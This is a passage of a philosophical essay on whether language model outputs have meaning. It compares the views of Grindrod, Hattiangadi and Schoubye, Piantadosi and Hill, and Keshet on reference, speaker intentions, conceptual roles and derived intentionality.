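Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. When asked, it can give information about Paris, rephrase that information and expand on it, whereas a parrot can do none of this with "Napoleon". Even early models such as BERT and GPT-2 showed promising results at sorting names into people, places and organisations without being trained specifically for the task.

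Evans himself thought that speakers must intend to take part in the practice of using a name. Grindrod drops this condition, which he says Evans needed mainly for names that belong to more than one thing, such as "Paris", which is also the name of a town in Texas. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens after somebody uses a name, such as how the conversation continues, can help settle which thing it referred to.

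Grindrod also applies Millikan's theory of language. People keep using a word because speakers and hearers both benefit when it has a certain effect, and Millikan calls producing that effect the word's stabilizing function. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. Each occurrence of a sentence gets its function from the earlier uses it descends from, whatever the speaker has in mind. A model's output, unlike the ant's trail, descends from earlier uses, and Grindrod argues that in learning where people use a word, the model has become sensitive to what they use it for.

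Grindrod denies this of a bigram model, a much simpler program that chooses each word based only on the one before it. But the difference between the two kinds of model looks like one of degree. If a bigram model produces "Paris" after "in", that is because people wrote "in Paris" to tell each other things. Grindrod might do better to accept that the program's individual words have meanings but say that they seldom form a sentence anybody could use.

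Freire and colleagues object that Millikan's theory doesn't show that a model connects words with the world *intentionally*, and so can't justify attributing mental properties to it. They are right, but Grindrod doesn't attribute any. He has more trouble with words such as "that", whose reference changes from one use to the next. Theories that explain this reference without the speaker's intentions usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what people can see around them, and a model has little access to any of these. He tentatively suggests that "that" can have more than one reference at once, one fixed by the speaker's intentions and another by what is publicly accessible. A model's "that" might then have only the public reference. Much of what a chatbot produces contains such words, though the sentence about Paris doesn't.

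### Must somebody intend it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025, forthcoming in an Oxford University Press volume) that nothing a language model produces has a literal meaning. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that models have no such intentions.

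To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and naturally assumes that she means one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention fixes what "bat" meant, even though the other reading was obvious and would have made her statement true.

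They then extend the argument to all words. A string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages, so something must determine which conventions apply to it. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about a car in Britain. They hold that the speaker's intentions determine which variety of English she is speaking. These intentions needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she means the animal because a thought containing the animal concept led her to speak.

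Grindrod cites Emma Borg's answer to arguments of this kind, which is that speakers' intentions may have been necessary to set up the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that people need those intentions every time they use a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that convention gives "bat" two meanings and doesn't settle which one is meant. But the surrounding words often do settle it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a chatbot that is asked whether any mammals can fly and produces the answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In their view, a reader who took this to be about sports equipment wouldn't, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, because there was nothing to misunderstand.

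That is hard to accept. Sita's case shows at most that a speaker's intention overrides the context when the two conflict. The context may still help determine what a sentence means when there is no intention behind it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their claim that models lack even unconscious intentions on how models work. Before text reaches a model, a program cuts it into short strings of characters, which may not be whole words, and replaces each with a number. The model learns to predict which numbers come next. Since the same design works for images and proteins, they conclude that a model has no way of knowing that its numbers stand for language. They add that "bat" gets the same number in both senses, so nothing in the model corresponds to Sita's choice of concept.

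The claim about "bat" is true only of what goes into the model. As Grindrod explains, earlier systems gave a word such as "bank" one fixed vector, whether the text was about rivers or money, but a transformer repeatedly adjusts the vector based on the surrounding words. The states associated with "bat" can therefore differ depending on whether the preceding conversation was about caves or cricket.

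The argument about proteins proves too much, because it would also show that people can't see. A nerve cell in the visual part of the brain receives much the same kind of signal as cells elsewhere, and nothing in the signal identifies it as coming from the eye.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye define unconscious beliefs in terms of internal units that correspond to things in some domain and vary systematically with their properties. We need probes and interventions like those on the Othello network to find out whether a model has such units, because describing the input or the training task isn't enough. The evidence might still favour their view for most words, but their argument doesn't provide that evidence.

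Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that outputs seem meaningful because readers in effect pretend that a competent English speaker produced them. They call the resulting meaning "ersatz" and accept that people can learn truths in this way. Somebody might even learn from the ant's trail that there is a bat in the window, but only by luck. This comparison is unhelpful because a good chatbot produces true sentences about capitals far too often for luck to explain. The most likely reason is that it is sensitive to how people use the words.

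### Stamps made of glass

Some people think a word can have a meaning without referring to anything. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defended language models on these grounds in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, shortly before chatbots became widely used. They pointed out that "justice" has no obvious referent, and that people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such accordion exists.

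Piantadosi and Hill's main example is a postage stamp. Stamps might be made of glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. People can make sense of these possibilities because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill favour conceptual role theory, the view that a concept gets its meaning from such relations with other concepts. They treat reference as an optional aspect of a word's role, which matters for some words and not others.

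Piantadosi and Hill think a model can recover some of the relations between human concepts from text, because those concepts shaped the text. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered important features of how colours are related to one another. They also argue that nobody can tell what a model's words mean from its architecture or training task, because meaning depends on how the model's internal states are related. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely heavily on architecture and training task as evidence.

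Conceptual roles don't fix what a word is about, as the example of Fido and Tibbles showed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar objection about "and". An electrical switch can be designed to turn on only when both its inputs are on, just as a sentence formed with the logical "and" is true only when both its parts are true, but the switch isn't expressing a thought. They conclude that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the sentences it joins already have content. As an argument against models, this relies on their earlier claim that a model's sentences have no content, so it isn't independent of that claim.

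The objection is more serious for "Paris". A model can relate the word to "France", "capital" and "Seine", but those words need meanings too, and Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary is in the same position. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that the word's role supplies part of its meaning and its history among English speakers supplies the reference. They can accept this because they don't deny that reference matters for some words, but then conceptual role alone doesn't make the sentence about Paris. Other philosophers and scientists who look for meaning inside the speaker resist the appeal to history. Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* is what they call an internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen.

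### Does the model mean anything by it?

A model's words might refer to Paris even if the model doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that the ability to refer doesn't entail communicative intentions, such as the intention to assert, clarify, persuade or deceive.

Freire and colleagues report two opposing views. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions, because it had no communicative goals or motives and couldn't take part in purposeful activity with others. Attah replies that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, which involves only "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". That sense seems too weak, since a fruit machine has many possible results but no communicative intentions.

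Piantadosi and Hill distinguished two senses of "intention": producing words from an internal representation of what they mean, and planning what the words will achieve. They thought models did the first, to the extent that their states had conceptual roles, and probably did some of the second, though less explicitly than people.

Researchers can test for planning, unlike Attah's condition. A woman who wants a friend to know that Paris is the capital of France will try other words if he misunderstands her, and stop once he understands. If a system did this reliably in unfamiliar situations, that would be some evidence that it had a goal. Montemayor's verdict was about a model that mainly continued text, and it may not apply to later systems trained to carry out tasks for users. But Grice required an intention that the speaker means the audience to recognise, which takes more than a goal,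 and none of these arguments shows that a model has such an intention.

### Derived meaning is still meaning

Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the contrast between intrinsic and derived intentionality to language models. In one of its examples, a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is malfunctioning but isn't mistaken, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't *is* mistaken. Keshet thinks models are like the thermometer. People can judge their outputs correct or incorrect, but the outputs are about things only because people interpret them. Keshet concludes that models therefore aren't morally responsible for what they produce.

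Keshet supports this by describing how a model works. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a further step picks one, often partly at random. He is right that this randomness isn't free choice. But he takes the description to show that the model has no intentionality of its own, which doesn't follow. If intentionality isn't a basic property, a complete description of a brain could omit it too. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical, so he needs to say which physical facts the model lacks.

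His best answer is that models trained on text don't sense the world or act in it. He acknowledges that some newer models also process images and sound, but cites studies in which text still influenced their output most. This is a reason to doubt how well those models use images and sound, but engineers might be able to improve that.

Freire and colleagues are more cautious in their review, a September 2026 preprint. They find no strong evidence that models really have the intentionality people attribute to them, but they don't rule out artificial minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in their 2026 paper, disagree with Keshet about whether a model's states can have meaning of their own.

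Even if Keshet is right that a model has only derived intentionality, its sentence about Paris could still have an ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, because it preserves what Carson meant, but they deny that a model preserves meaning.

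To show this, they imagine that the people who wrote a model's training text spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. The model would presumably learn the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to whether its outputs are intelligible. But a photocopier would also print the same marks if Carson had written in English*, and they count its copies as meaningful. The marks would mean something else because they came from different people, and the same could be true of a model's words.

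A better reason to distinguish the two is that a model produces new sentences. Carson meant every sentence in her book, while perhaps nobody has ever meant a given sentence that a model produces. However, English speakers don't fix the meanings of sentences one at a time. Their words and ways of combining them give meanings to sentences that nobody has used yet. If a model's words inherit their meanings from English speakers, its new sentences can be meaningful too.

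A language model may produce a new sentence that no one vouches for. English speakers have the authority to determine what "Paris is the capital of France" means, but that doesn't make any of them answerable for its truth when a chatbot produces it. A journalist who checks the sentence and publishes it under her own name becomes answerable for its truth without changing its meaning.

Since these are separate matters, the positions combine in several ways:

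| | Is the output meaningful? | Does the model mean anything by it? | Does the model have content of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Its words can refer | Left open | Not needed for reference |
| Grindrod | Yes | Not needed | Doubtful |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, readers only treat it as meaningful | No | No |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes, in important respects | Yes, to a limited extent | Yes, through conceptual roles |
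| Keshet | Yes, through human interpretation | No | No |

Sentences can be meaningful even if the thing that displays them has no original intentionality, as in a printed encyclopedia. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since an encyclopedia has human authors. But their argument also depends on the claim that meaning requires an intention behind each use, which is its weakest part.

The difference matters when a chatbot produces a false sentence, such as "Lyon is the capital of France". As with the misprint about icebergs, it doesn't follow that the machine is mistaken. It is mistaken only if some state inside it represents Lyon as the capital, and we can't tell that from the sentence alone.
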